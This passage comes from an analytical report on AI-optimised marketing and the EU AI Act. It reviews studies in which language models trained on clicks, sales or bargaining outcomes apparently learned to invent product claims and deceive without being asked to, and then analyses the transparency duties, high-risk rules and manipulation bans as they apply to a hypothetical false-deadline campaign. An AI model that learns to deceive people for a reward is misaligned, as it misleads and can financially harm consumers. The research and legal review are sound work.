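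The evidence for the 14% rise is weak. GPT-4o judged each set of 1,024 pitches three times, flagging 18, 26 and 26 of the untrained model's pitches and 28, 26 and 26 of the trained model's. The counts differed in only one of the three rounds. Even with a perfectly consistent judge, a sample of this size gives a standard error of about 0.7 percentage points, twice the measured rise.

El and Zou found some support for the general direction when they repeated the experiment with customers described by age, sex, education, location and income. Flagged pitches rose again for both models and both training methods, so all eight comparisons across the two experiments showed increases. The comparisons aren't independent, because each pair of trained models shares a baseline. The largest increase was for Llama with text feedback, from 2.44% to 3.58%. But winning customers evidently didn't require much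 more deception, since Qwen with text feedback gained 7.75 points in share of choices while its flagged pitches rose only from 1.17% to about 1.24%.

The paper's strongest result comes from an experiment in which models wrote social media posts about news articles and competed for likes. The judge looked for figures that were missing from the source article, which is a clearer test than asking whether a pitch might be unlawful. Training with text feedback raised Qwen's rate of such figures from 1.66% to 4.79%, far more than chance would explain, but lowered Llama's from 7.78% to 5.53%. A company therefore can't assume that a result for one model will hold for another.

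El and Zou also asked people to compare pitches from the untrained Llama and the version trained with text feedback. People preferred the trained model's pitches in 520 of 925 choices, or 56.2%, which is close to the simulated result. This is good evidence that the gain in persuasion carries over to human readers. It doesn't show whether the deception would keep working in a real market, where buyers eventually receive the product. In one example, the trained model described a watch case as silicone, although the product description never mentioned the material. A customer who received hard plastic could return the case and leave a bad review. El and Zou acknowledge that real users might penalise invented claims in ways their simulated users did not.

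Researchers disagree about how far to trust simulated people. *Position* (2025), a paper in favour of the method, cites a test in which GPT-4 predicted 91% of the variation in average effects across 70 US experiments, after a statistical adjustment. Gui and Toubia (2023), in *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior*, compared simulated demand for 40 products with a real experiment and found that the simulation could give implausible results. They think this happens because changing one detail of the prompt also changes what the model assumes about everything else. For instance, if the prompt mentions that a customer's account is about to expire, the model might simulate a more loyal customer than it would for a plain email. The difference in clicks would then reflect the customer's loyalty as well as the deadline.

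### Similar experiments outside advertising

The closest follow-up studies are on bargaining and customer service. *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026) trained AI agents to get the best deal for themselves when one side knew more than the other. The agents became more deceptive even though nothing in the reward favoured deception. This happened despite a penalty for moving too far from the original model. Meta used a similar penalty for AdLlama, and it may protect less against false claims than one might hope. However, the agents were bargaining with other AI agents that were somewhat credulous.

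*Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) studied customer-service decisions such as refunds. In one of the models tested, the deception rate was 21% before any extra training. It rose to between 23% and 25% after training that favoured the business, and fell to 17% or 18% after training that favoured honesty. The paper calls this "directional evidence rather than a confirmed replication", which seems right for changes of a few points. The high starting rate is arguably more worrying than the changes.

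Bie and colleagues, engineers at Kuaishou, describe the same problem in a working notification system. They considered training their writing model directly on predicted clicks, but warned that it would learn to add celebrities' names and specific numbers, which attract clicks whether or not they match the video. They call such inventions "unacceptable" and used the click model only to rank finished drafts. They give no error rates, so this is expert testimony more than measurement. But the company decided against the stronger method despite having a commercial reason to use it.

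AI systems can also mislead people without making false statements. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), chatbots told to promote sponsored books used superlatives and emotional language for them 96 percentage points more often than for other books, but outright fabrication was only 3 points more common. The figures don't transfer directly to email, because these chatbots were instructed to persuade and the shoppers could reply. But they suggest that a fact-checker who looked only for false sentences would miss most of the persuasion.

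### How strong is the case for unintended deception?

A system that rewards only clicks will favour a false message whenever that message gets the most clicks. No experiment is needed to show this. The open questions are how often models write false messages and how often those messages get the most clicks.

El and Zou's untrained models may be more informative than their trained ones about how often models write false claims. If 2.28% of the untrained Llama's pitches misrepresent the product, and each draft is an independent attempt, a batch of 40 has about a 60% chance of containing at least one misrepresentation. At the trained model's 2.60%, the chance is about 65%. Writing 40 drafts therefore raises the risk much more than the training does. Newer and larger models may well make fewer false claims, but the meal-kit company's employee never told the model to be accurate, whereas El and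 Zou did.

There is hardly any evidence on how often false candidate messages win. The field trials report clicks, purchases and sometimes returns, but they do not compare how truthful the winning and losing messages were. The lower return rate at the retailer Fang and colleagues studied is a reason to doubt that misleading messages dominate in practice, at least where a company cares about repeat customers.

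Click optimisation therefore probably sometimes promotes a false claim that nobody asked for, but nobody knows how often. The stronger claim that models consistently become more deceptive when trained to sell is plausible but unproven for advertising. El and Zou's sales figures are too small and noisy to establish it, and their social media results differ between models.

Companies that run these tests could find out by taking a random sample of winning and losing messages from past campaigns, checking each claim against the advertiser's records, and comparing refunds and complaints. Detecting a rise in false claims from 2% to 3% would take roughly 3,800 messages in each group, a manageable number for a platform whose advertisers produce millions of variants a month.

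## Direct interaction and direct exposure in the EU AI Act

The AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, bans a few practices, sets demanding requirements for a list of "high-risk" uses, and requires companies to disclose some other uses of AI. Which of these rules apply to a marketing pipeline depends mostly on what the system is for and how its output reaches people. The experiments on AI advertising don't settle how often these systems produce false claims, but that frequency has little effect on which rules apply.

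Article 50 sets out the disclosure duties, which began to apply on 2 August 2026. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), dated 20 July, explain how the Commission interprets them. The guidelines are not binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but they are still the best indication of how regulators will treat a given campaign.

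### Providers and deployers

Article 50 divides its duties between providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority, except for personal, non-professional purposes. Providers must build disclosure into the system, while deployers must label certain kinds of finished content.

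In the email version of the meal-kit campaign, the software vendor is the provider and the meal-kit company is the deployer. The employee who typed the prompt is not a separate deployer, because employees act on the company's instructions. If the company retrained the vendor's system on its own past campaigns and used it under its own name, it would become the provider of a new system. The developer of the underlying language model has no Article 50 duties for the model itself, although other parts of the Act cover general-purpose models.

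The European Commission interprets "authority" as responsibility for the decision to use the system and for how it is used, which does not require technical control. A company that commissions an advertisement without deciding or controlling whether and how its agency uses AI is therefore not a deployer. This is sensible for a small business that does not know what software its agency uses. However, a company can also avoid deployer duties by leaving those decisions to the agency, while a competitor that includes AI instructions in its brief may become subject to those duties.

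A platform that only distributes content made by others is not a deployer either. The Commission encourages such platforms to preserve AI marks and labels, but Article 50 doesn't require them to.

Platform tools that alter advertisements automatically, as Meta's did for Bookshop.org and REI, are harder to classify. The guidelines contain no example of this. They recognise that a platform can be the provider of an AI system it builds into its service, so the main uncertainty is who deploys the tool. An advertiser that knowingly switches the feature on has decided to use it and is the deployer. If the platform switches it on without the advertiser's knowledge, the platform has made that decision and has done more than distribute someone else's content, so it is probably the deployer for that alteration.

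A platform could reply that the advertiser chose an automated campaign, accepted the terms and could have opted out. It could also point out that the platform in the Commission's example of a deployer makes visuals for its own marketing, whereas these visuals advertise another company's product. Those arguments have some force if the setting was easy to see, but much less if the advertiser's staff found the change by accident. A contract would not settle the matter either. Meta's paused terms would have made advertisers "solely responsible" for AI changes, which could determine who compensates whom, but the deployer under the Act is whoever has authority over the system's use.

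| Situation | Provider | Deployer |
|---|---|---|
| An employee writes emails with a vendor's tool | Vendor | Meal-kit company |
| An agency makes the advertisement and decides how to use AI | Maker of the agency's tool | Agency |
| The company knowingly switches on a platform's AI feature | Platform | Meal-kit company |
| The platform switches on a feature without the company's knowledge | Platform | Probably the platform |
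| The platform shows an AI-made advertisement that the company uploaded | Maker of the tool the company used | Meal-kit company |

### Telling people that they are dealing with an AI

Article 50(1) applies to AI systems that the provider intends to interact directly with people. The provider must design these systems so that people know they are interacting with an AI. The words "interact" and "directly" are difficult to apply to marketing.

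The European Commission describes interaction as a two-way exchange of information or actions with "a genuine conversational or responsive character". One prompt and one reply are enough, and the AI can start the exchange. The interaction is direct if no other person passes on the output. When a customer service employee uses AI to draft an answer and then sends it, the customer is interacting with the employee. A company cannot avoid the duty merely because its staff could step in; they have to review the output properly and send it as the main correspondents.

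The meal-kit email most likely falls outside Article 50(1), although the guidelines include no example of a one-way campaign email. Recipients cannot send anything to the model, and if their replies go to an unread inbox, there is no exchange. An employee also launches the campaign, so the company arguably passes on the output.

One could argue that the duty covers the adaptive test, because the Commission's definition of interaction includes actions as well as words and mentions AI content that elicits a human response. A click is an action, and the test responds to clicks by changing what it sends. In the meal-kit test, however, one person's click changes the emails that other people receive. Software that adjusted each person's next notification to that person's last click would be closer to an exchange. Even then, the duty would probably not apply, because the Commission lists recommender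 systems, which also respond to individual behaviour, among the systems that do not interact directly with people.

If the company instead uses an AI sales agent that emails lapsed subscribers and answers their replies, this is direct interaction. The Commission expects agents that handle correspondence to disclose that they are artificial and on whose behalf they act, and it gives an AI label at the top of an agent's email as an example of a suitable notice. People must have the information by the first interaction at the latest, so the label probably belongs on the opening email. Disclosure isn't required when the use of AI is obvious, but the Commission limits this exception to situations with almost no doubt, which would rarely include a fluent email to the general public.

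The two opening emails could be identical, including the false deadline, and only the agent's would need a label. One reason to treat them differently is that people who think they are writing to an employee may reveal more or rely more heavily on the answers than people who read a mass mailing. The Commission says the duty is meant to help people calibrate their trust and avoid relying too much on AI. But recipients of the one-way email also have to decide how far to trust it, and Article 50(1) gives them less information about the system even though they can't ask it why their account is closing.

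### Marking output so that software can recognise it

Under Article 50(2), providers of systems that generate or alter text, images, audio or video must mark the output in a machine-readable form, such as a watermark or metadata. They must also make a means of detecting the marks available. These duties apply whether or not a person interacts with the system, so they can cover an email that recipients cannot reply to.

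The European Commission exempts working material in advertising production from marking, but the final output needs a mark. In a system like the one Lee and colleagues described, early drafts passed only to other models could therefore remain unmarked. The meal-kit company sends all 40 of its variants to customers during the adaptive test, so each is a final output and needs a mark, even if it loses the test.

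Very short outputs, such as single words, image captions and interface labels, are also exempt. A button that reads "Reactivate" needs no mark. The sentence "Your account closes tonight" would be covered in an email, because it is part of a longer text that needs a mark. As the title of a search advertisement, it may be exempt because it is about as long as a caption, but the Commission gives no word limit. Providers of systems such as *Interactor*, which can generate titles while a person is searching, will need to know whether those titles must be marked.

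Standard editing is also exempt. Correcting grammar, slightly polishing the style or filling in pixels so that a picture fits a new format requires no mark. Rewriting a text so that its style, structure and meaning change does require a mark. For example, changing "We'd love to have you back" to "Your account closes tonight" is clearly more than standard editing.

The marking duty doesn't cover software that only selects, ranks or arranges existing content, so it excludes ad delivery and the adaptive test's choice of a winner. It probably also excludes an advertisement that a platform assembles from unaltered catalogue data. A mark can show that AI produced a sentence, but not that software chose the sentence for a particular person.

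Most people exposed to marked content will never see the information in the mark. Article 50 requires that they receive it by the time they are first exposed to the content, but the Commission interprets first exposure as the moment when someone decides to check the content and opens a detection tool. Few people will do that with a marketing email. The marks are more useful to authorities and researchers. If the marks survived delivery, a researcher with a large collection of advertisements could estimate how many were AI-made. But providers do not have to record the content's full history, so the researcher could not expect to find the prompt, the losing variants or the optimisation objective.

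Article 50(3) requires deployers of certain AI systems to inform the people exposed to them, even if those people never converse with the system. It covers systems that infer emotions or intentions from biometric data, such as facial images, or use such data to sort people into categories. A shop screen that estimates the age of passers-by from their faces to choose an advertisement would normally need a notice. A system that infers from someone's past clicks that they respond to deadlines would not, because ordinary click history is not biometric data.

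### Visible labels for deepfakes and some text

Article 50(4) requires deployers to label deepfakes in a way that people can perceive without special software. A deepfake is AI-made or AI-altered image, audio or video content that resembles existing people, objects, places or events and would falsely appear authentic or truthful.

The European Commission reads "existing" broadly, to include things that could plausibly exist. A realistic but invented customer in a video can therefore count, even if the deployer does not intend to deceive anyone. The deployer also has to consider everyone reasonably likely to see the content, including children and older people, and cannot rely on what an average viewer would notice.

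Several of the Commission's examples of what does and doesn't count as a deepfake come from advertising. An AI-generated video of a celebrity influencer in a promotion counts, as does an AI-generated product image that could mislead people about the product, for instance by making it look better than it is. A picture of a real car against an AI-generated background doesn't count, provided it doesn't mislead people about the car. A cheese campaign with mice arguing in human language doesn't count either.

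By these standards, an AI-made photograph that shows more food than the meal-kit box contains needs a label. REI's distorted bicycle might also have needed one if the picture had run in the EU under these rules and viewers could have taken the bicycle for the real product. REI could hardly have labelled a picture it did not know existed, so it matters who deploys an automatic platform tool.

Deepfakes in evidently creative, satirical or fictional works need only a lighter disclosure that does not spoil the work. Some advertisements may qualify, but the Commission excludes a teleshopping-style video in which simulated consumers demonstrate a product. It also excludes a video of a synthetic influencer testing a sponsored product if the video focuses only on what the product does. Labeling an advertisement "AI-generated" does not make it lawful if it is otherwise misleading.

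The rule for text is narrower, since deployers must label AI-generated text only if they publish it to inform the public on matters of public interest. According to the Commission, this duty does not cover advertising copy and product descriptions that make no claims about subjects such as health, consumer safety or sustainability. The message "Your account closes tonight" therefore needs no visible label under this rule in either version of the campaign, whoever the deployer is.

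Suppose one of the variants instead says that the company's dinners lower cholesterol. The exclusion for advertising copy no longer covers it, but the duty applies only if the company publishes the text and the text is meant to inform the public. A detailed health claim on the company's website would probably meet both conditions, but a very short slogan might not, because the Commission excludes short texts that convey no real knowledge, opinions or facts.

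It is less certain whether an email to 100,000 lapsed subscribers counts as published. The Commission excludes private correspondence and closed groups, but includes text that a fairly large and indeterminate number of unrelated people can read, even behind a subscription. A claim generated for a single viewer may fall outside the rule. The Commission gives the similar example of a chatbot's news summary that only the person who asked for it can see. If the comparison holds, a company could avoid the labelling duty for a health claim by generating a different version for each person.

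Public-interest text also needs no label if it has had human review or editorial control and someone holds editorial responsibility for it. The Commission requires the reviewer to know the subject and, at a minimum, check the facts. Spell-checking, automated review and quick approval are not enough, and the exception lapses if an AI makes substantive changes after the reviewer has approved the text.

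This standard applies only to text on matters of public interest, and even then a company can label the text instead of reviewing it. A reviewer applying the standard to the meal-kit email would have asked whether the company was really closing accounts, but Article 50 does not require the company to check the deadline.

### Elections and jobs on the high-risk list

Companies may sell and use high-risk AI systems only if the systems meet requirements such as risk management, accuracy and human oversight. Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses in eight areas. Two entries are relevant to advertising, point 8(b) on elections and point 4(a) on recruitment. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) give examples for both.

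Point 8(b) covers systems intended to influence the outcome of an election or referendum, or the way people vote. It excludes "AI systems whose output natural persons are not directly exposed to", such as tools for organising a campaign. A provider can also exempt a listed system that performs only a limited task, such as a narrow procedural step or an improvement to finished human work. This exemption does not apply if the system profiles people, meaning it uses personal data to evaluate things such as their interests or likely behaviour.

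| System | High-risk under the draft? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Targets and delivers political advertisements | Yes | Its purpose is to influence voters |
| Chats with voters to win support for a candidate | Yes | Its purpose is to influence voters |
| Drafts slogans for a party to review and deliver | No | It helps to prepare campaign material |
| Checks the tone of campaign texts written by people | Could be exempt | It improves finished human work |
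| Targets advertisements for a vacancy at social media users | Yes | It affects who learns about the job |
| Writes a job description from requirements set by a recruiter | Exempt | It performs a narrow procedural task |
| Promotes an employer without advertising a vacancy | No | It offers no specific job |

#### Why the slogan generator is left out

The European Commission says that systems that draft political advertising without distributing it help prepare campaign materials and are not intended to influence the outcome of an election. This is hard to accept as it stands, because a tool designed to write political slogans has little purpose other than to influence elections.

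The tone checker example adds to the doubt. The Commission accepts that such a tool arguably falls within point 8(b), and suggests that it could be exempt because it only improves texts people have already written. A tool that adjusts a slogan would then need an exemption, while a tool that writes the whole slogan would not. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act, still requires providers that use the exemption to document their assessment and register the system. The slogan generator's provider would not have to do either.

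The exclusion for indirect exposure is a better explanation. Voters read the slogan, but it comes from a party that has reviewed it and decided to use it. On this reading, "directly exposed" resembles "direct interaction" in Article 50(1), where the interaction is not direct if a person passes on the AI's output.

However, the draft also contains a general rule that human involvement does not affect whether a system is on the high-risk list. The European Commission reasons that a person's involvement cannot change the system's purpose, and that high-risk systems must have human oversight anyway. It adds that providers cannot exempt a system simply by requiring human involvement. Yet the slogan generator seems to stay off the list because the party reviews and delivers the slogans.

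The two positions can be partly reconciled. The general rule is aimed at providers who add a human supervisor to a system still used for a listed purpose. In the slogan example, the party decides whether the output reaches voters at all. Point 8(b) also contains its own exclusion based on exposure, and a specific exclusion can reasonably take priority over a general principle.

This works only if the party makes a real choice. The slogan example sets no standard for the review, whereas the Article 50 guidelines require fact-checking for human review to count. A campaign worker could approve 40 slogans in a minute and pass them to a separate system that tests them on voters. Only the testing and targeting system would be high-risk, not the one that wrote the slogans.

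The draft partly deals with this through a rule on combined systems. If several AI systems form part of a larger one and their joint outputs materially influence an individual decision, the Commission assesses them together. A single product that writes, tests and delivers political advertisements would therefore probably be high-risk as a whole. If an employee instead copied the slogans from one company's product to another's, the two products together probably would not be high-risk, even though voters might see the same advertisements.

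There are good reasons to regulate targeting more strictly than drafting. Voters can read and criticise a slogan, but they cannot see why a campaign sent it to them or what it sent to their neighbours. A rule for every drafting tool might also cover ordinary writing software. But when a campaign generates many drafts to find the most effective one, the drafting is part of how it influences voters. Lee and colleagues' email experiments suggest that the choice of text can substantially affect whether people open a message.

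#### What the European Partnership for Democracy wants changed

The European Partnership for Democracy (EPD), a network of pro-democracy organisations, had worried that the word "intended" would make point 8(b) too narrow to cover even the microtargeting of political advertisements. EPD's *Intentionality Unlocked* mostly welcomes the draft and calls its scope much broader than expected. The remaining criticisms concern systems that influence voters less openly.

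The draft leaves out voter analytics systems that polling and research organisations use solely to inform people. EPD argues that the same analysis often feeds directly into microtargeting and should then be classed as high-risk. It also wants a separate entry for recommender systems tuned to promote or suppress electoral content, and a clearer rule on when general-purpose chatbots are covered. The draft excludes chatbots with sufficient safeguards, such as refusing to give voting advice, but EPD finds it unclear whether other chatbots are covered.

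EPD lists generating campaign material among the excluded uses and does not object to it. But its test for voter analytics is whether the output feeds directly into activities that influence voters. A slogan generator would seem to meet that test more easily than a database of voters' opinions, since the party shows voters the slogan itself. If the Commission adopted EPD's test for analytics, it would have to explain why drafting tools should be treated differently.

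#### Why job advertisements are on the list

Point 4(a) covers recruitment, including the placing of targeted job advertisements. It applies even if applicants never converse with the system. The European Commission reasons that targeting determines who finds out about a vacancy and who feels encouraged to apply.

Some of the people most affected by an advertising system receive none of its output. If a system shows an engineering vacancy mostly to men, the women who never see it lose a chance to apply. A requirement of direct exposure, like the one in point 8(b), would not cover them. The recruitment entry shows that EU legislators can regulate an advertising system for its effects on people who have no contact with it.

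A system that targets job advertisements is always high-risk under the draft if it relies on profiling. Without profiling, it is high-risk if it meaningfully affects access to work or could lead to discrimination. The Commission excludes advertisements placed purely by context, such as a nursing vacancy on a nursing website, because anyone who visits the site can see them. It also excludes targeting that follows directly from objective requirements of the job, such as a professional licence.

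Drafting tools can also be high-risk in recruitment. A tool that turns a recruiter's list of tasks and qualifications into a job description is exempt, but one that selects the qualifications itself is not, because they affect who can get the job. The draft leaves the political slogan generator off the high-risk list altogether, even though it determines much more of its content than the exempt tool does.

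Ordinary commercial advertising is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses, which is exhaustive, though the Commission can amend it under the Act's procedure. Profiling removes the exemption from systems already on the list but does not add new ones. Predicting who will click on the meal-kit advertisement therefore does not make a delivery system high-risk. If the platform also offers the system for targeting job vacancies, the system would be high-risk for that use, even though the predictions might come from the same model and personal data.

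The difference in stakes justifies some of this. Missing a job opportunity can affect someone's income for years, while a false deadline for a meal-kit subscription usually costs much less. Harm from commercial advertising can still add up when a campaign reaches millions of people, but Annex III classifies systems by use, not by how many people they reach.

### Dates and enforcement

The EU changed the Act's timetable in 2026 through Regulation 2026/1744, the Digital Omnibus on AI. It entered into force on 27 July, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). The European Parliament and Council explained that delays to technical standards and to national supervision had made compliance more burdensome than expected. The timeline in European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, gives the current dates.

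| Rules | Date from which they apply |
|---|---|
| Article 50, apart from the transition for marking | 2 August 2026 |
| Machine-readable marking by generative systems already on the market before 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk uses in Annex III, including points 4(a) and 8(b) | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2028 |

The transition for older systems has just ended, so advertising tools that were on the market before August must now mark their output too. The high-risk requirements for political and job advertising do not apply until December 2027, so elections before then will take place without them. The standards that companies could use to show compliance are mostly unfinished. European Parliament Research reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and that only one of the standards for high-risk systems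 had appeared by October 2026.

The European Commission published its draft high-risk guidelines for consultation on 19 May 2026. EPD expected the final version by the end of the year, but none appears to be public as of early December. The treatment of the slogan generator and the tone checker could therefore still change.

Breaches of Article 50 carry fines of up to €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized businesses, the limit is the lower of the two. If the meal-kit company were a business of that size with a turnover of €40 million, its maximum fine would be €1.2 million. Anyone with grounds to suspect a breach can complain to the authorities, although recipients of a one-way email may have no way of knowing that AI was involved.

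The Omnibus also makes the Commission responsible for supervising AI systems built into very large online platforms. The Commission supervises the platform as provider, and as deployer if the platform uses the system itself. Advertisers that use the same system generally remain under national authorities. If a platform's automatic tool put an unlabelled deepfake into the meal-kit company's advertisement, the Commission would supervise the platform and a national authority would supervise the meal-kit company. Before either authority could enforce the labelling duty, it would have to establish whether the platform or the meal-kit company was the deployer.

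## When advertising becomes prohibited manipulation in the EU

Article 5 of the AI Act could do more than Article 50 to stop the meal-kit company's false deadline, because it bans some AI practices outright, including certain kinds of manipulation and deception. Article 50 doesn't require anyone to check whether the company is really closing accounts. Article 5's bans cover selling an AI system, putting it into service and using it. They can apply to software that writes emails or chooses who sees an advertisement, because the person affected doesn't have to converse with the system.

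Two of the AI Act's bans are relevant to marketing. Article 5(1)(a) covers manipulative and deceptive techniques, and Article 5(1)(b) covers exploiting people who are vulnerable because of their age, disability or social or economic situation. The most detailed explanation of both is in the European Commission's non-binding *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025). The Commission says authorities should interpret the bans narrowly because breaches carry the Act's highest fines.

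### The tests for manipulation

A system breaches Article 5(1)(a) only if it meets every test in the provision, as the German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, explains in *Prohibited practices*. The meal-kit email probably meets most of them.

To count as prohibited manipulation, an AI system must use a subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive technique. Subliminal techniques influence people without their awareness, for example by flashing an image too briefly to notice. Purposefully manipulative techniques are designed or objectively aim to influence people in a way that undermines their free choice. Deceptive techniques present false or misleading information with the aim or effect of deceiving people. For example, the false claim "Your account closes tonight" is probably deceptive because it gives people a reason to act now.

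**Distortion.** The technique must have the objective or effect of materially distorting behaviour, which means more than a minor influence. The European Commission borrows from consumer law, so an authority needs to show only that the technique is likely to have this effect. The authority would normally consider the effect on an average member of the targeted group, but it can consider particular individuals if the messages are highly personalised.

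In the invented campaign, the false deadline raised the click rate from 2% to 3%. Under the average-person test, an authority would have to judge how a typical lapsed subscriber would react to the news that their account was closing. The test is not statistical, so the company could not settle the question by arguing that the influence was minor because 97% of recipients still ignored the email.

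**Impaired decision.** The distortion must appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision. An informed decision requires knowing the options and their risks and benefits. People who receive the false deadline can still find out what the meals cost, but they wrongly believe that they will lose the account if they wait until tomorrow. It is debatable whether this is an appreciable impairment. The case would be stronger if closing the account meant losing something valuable, such as unused credit.

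The prohibition applies only if people take a decision that they would not otherwise have taken. In the invented figures, the false claim added 60 subscriptions. Nobody can tell which 60 subscribers these were, but an authority wouldn't have to identify them. The company's own randomised test would be useful evidence, although it recorded clicks, not subscriptions.

**Significant harm.** The decision must also do significant harm, or be reasonably likely to do so, whether the victim is the person who took it, someone else or a whole group. The harm can be physical, psychological, financial or economic. The European Commission would consider how severe, lasting and reversible the harm is, how many people it affects, and how vulnerable they are.

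The meal-kit campaign probably fails this last test. If the first box costs €60, someone who orders it because of the false deadline and then cancels has probably eaten the food, may get a refund, and has lost at most €60.

The harm has to result from a distorted decision, so people who worry about their accounts but do nothing would not help to meet the test. The European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026) uses the same reasoning to conclude that neither ban covers systems that make sexual deepfakes of real people, because these systems do not manipulate the victims into harmful behaviour. The EU has since banned such systems separately, with effect from 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026).

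### When nobody intended the deception

The fact that no employee at the meal-kit company asked for a false deadline does not rule out a breach, because Article 5(1)(a) covers techniques that have either the objective or the effect of distorting behaviour. The European Commission says that a system may learn deceptive techniques, for example through reinforcement learning, simply because they improve its performance at its task. This could happen with a model trained on clicks, although the evidence that such training makes advertising more deceptive is still weak.

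A company could argue that in the Act's ban on "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques", "purposefully" applies to both adjectives. The wording allows this reading, but the Commission treats deceptive techniques as a separate category and does not require a human purpose even for manipulative ones. Only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the point.

The Commission is more lenient towards errors. A generative system that incidentally produces false information may fall outside the ban if its provider has warned users about its limitations and built in suitable safeguards, and if nobody intends or uses it for sensitive purposes such as health or elections. The false deadline might have qualified when the model first drafted it. But the adaptive test then sent it to more people because it was getting clicks, so it is hard to call its later spread incidental. The warning would also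 have gone to the employee using the software, not to the recipients who were at risk of being deceived.

### Ordinary advertising and personalisation

According to the European Commission, Recital 29 in the Act's explanatory introduction means that common and legitimate commercial practices such as advertising are not "in themselves" harmful manipulation. Personalising an advertisement to someone's preferences is not inherently manipulative either, and complying with data protection and consumer law reduces the risk of a breach. This offers little protection to a company whose advertisement is false, because misleading customers is not a legitimate practice.

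The Commission's distinction between persuasion and manipulation is harder to apply. The Commission describes persuasion as transparent, and expects it to give people accurate information and explain what the AI system aims to do and how it works. Its example of manipulation is a system that secretly infers consumers' emotions and offers them higher prices when they are most likely to buy.

Most optimised advertising falls between these descriptions. Recipients of the variant that truthfully announces a lower delivery fee can see that the company wants to sell them something, but they do not learn that software chose the wording in a test. If lawful persuasion always required telling them this, very few automated campaigns would qualify. Legislators can hardly have intended that, given recital 29. In practice, the harm test keeps most of these campaigns outside the ban, regardless of how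 an authority classifies their techniques.

The same is true of a delivery system that shows deadlines mainly to people who respond to them. The Commission's examples of manipulative techniques include highly persuasive messages tailored to someone's personal data or individual vulnerabilities. The platform's targeting could fit that description, but to be prohibited it would also have to be likely to cause significant harm.

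### Exploiting age, disability or hardship

Article 5(1)(b) protects people who are easier to exploit because of their age, a disability, or a difficult social or economic position. As under Article 5(1)(a), the ban applies only if the system has the objective or effect of materially distorting behaviour in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. But the system doesn't have to use a deceptive or manipulative technique, so even a truthful advertisement can breach the ban. The ban also has no separate test of impaired decision-making, because the European Commission considers that the vulnerability already limits people's ability to make informed decisions.

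The economic category covers people in extreme poverty and can include people in temporary difficulty, such as unemployment or excessive debt. It does not cover loneliness, which anyone can experience, although exploiting lonely people may breach Article 5(1)(a). General indicators of wealth, such as the model of someone's phone, do not count either.

The original meal-kit campaign goes to every lapsed subscriber, so it does not single out a vulnerable group. The table uses invented amounts to show how the answer changes with the product and the audience.

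| Campaign | Possible loss per person | Exploits a listed vulnerability? | Prohibited? |
|---|---|---|---|
| False deadline for meal kits, sent to all lapsed subscribers | €60 | No | Probably not |
| False deadline for high-interest credit, sent to all former borrowers | €1,200 | No | Possibly, under Article 5(1)(a) |
| High-interest credit, aimed at people in debt | €1,200 and a worse debt problem | Yes | Probably, under Article 5(1)(b), if the loans are predatory |
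| False deadline for meal kits, sent to children | €60 or less | Possibly | Probably not for a single message |

#### High-interest credit

Suppose a lender sends another false claim, "Your account closes tonight", to 100,000 former borrowers. Someone who responds by borrowing €3,000 at 40% annual interest and repays it all after a year owes €1,200 in interest. This is 20 times the price of the meal-kit box, and a borrower who can't repay may face further costs for years.

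Whether €1,200 is significant depends partly on the borrower's finances and on what they would have done without the email. Someone who would have taken a similar loan elsewhere loses little from the false claim. The guidelines set no minimum amount. In its 2026 report, the European Commission said it would watch how national authorities interpret significant financial harm in AI-enabled scams and fraud. Those decisions could also affect advertisements for credit.

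#### People in debt

If the lender aims its campaign at people already in serious debt, Article 5(1)(b) becomes relevant, and the advertisement no longer has to be false for the prohibition to apply. The European Commission gives a very similar example that involves no conversation with an AI system. An algorithm targets advertisements for predatory financial products at people in low-income postcodes who are in a dire financial situation.

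The rule is less clear if the lender asks only for clicks and the ad delivery system learns by itself that people in debt respond. The Commission says that a system does not automatically exploit poorer people just because its biased training data happens to disadvantage them. That changes if the system targets a close proxy for their situation, such as a postcode. A company can also exploit people by failing to correct a system that it knows unlawfully discriminates against them and is likely to cause them significant harm.

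A company's knowledge matters even though the ban does not formally require intent. A lender that never checks who sees its advertisements may be in a better legal position than one that checks and does nothing. The Commission expects companies to prevent harm they could reasonably foresee, which weakens the incentive not to check but doesn't remove it.

#### Children

The ban's protection for children covers everyone under 18. The Commission recommends a precautionary approach because a risk that is acceptable for adults may be unacceptable for children. But one false email about a meal-kit account is unlikely to cause a child significant harm, and few children could place the order.

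Repeated, personalised messages would be more serious than the meal-kit email. The Commission gives the example of a game that analyses each child's behaviour and creates unpredictable rewards to encourage compulsive play, which could affect sleep, concentration and schoolwork. A notification system that learned over months which deadlines bring a particular child back to an app would be much closer to this game.

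### Can small losses add up to significant harm?

If each of the 60 extra subscribers loses €60, the meal-kit campaign costs them €3,600 in total. If 10,000 businesses get the same result with the same vendor's software, the total is €36 million, although nobody loses more than €60 to any one campaign.

The wording of Article 5(1)(a) gives some support for adding these losses together, because it covers significant harm to a "group of persons" as well as to individuals. If at least one member of the group always had to suffer significant harm, the reference to groups would seem to add nothing, since significant harm to any individual is already covered. The European Commission also lists the number of people affected and cumulative effects among the relevant factors. A practical reason to add the losses together is that people rarely pursue a loss of €60, so a system that takes a little from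 many people may face few complaints.

But the Commission also says in the same guidelines that "individual effects should be always material and significant in each case". The reference to groups can have a purpose even if small losses are not added together. One of the Commission's examples is a deepfake of a real person that also harms others of the same ethnic origin. And if small losses were added together, almost any misleading campaign with a large enough audience could be a prohibited AI practice. Consumer law already covers misleading advertising and does not require significant harm.

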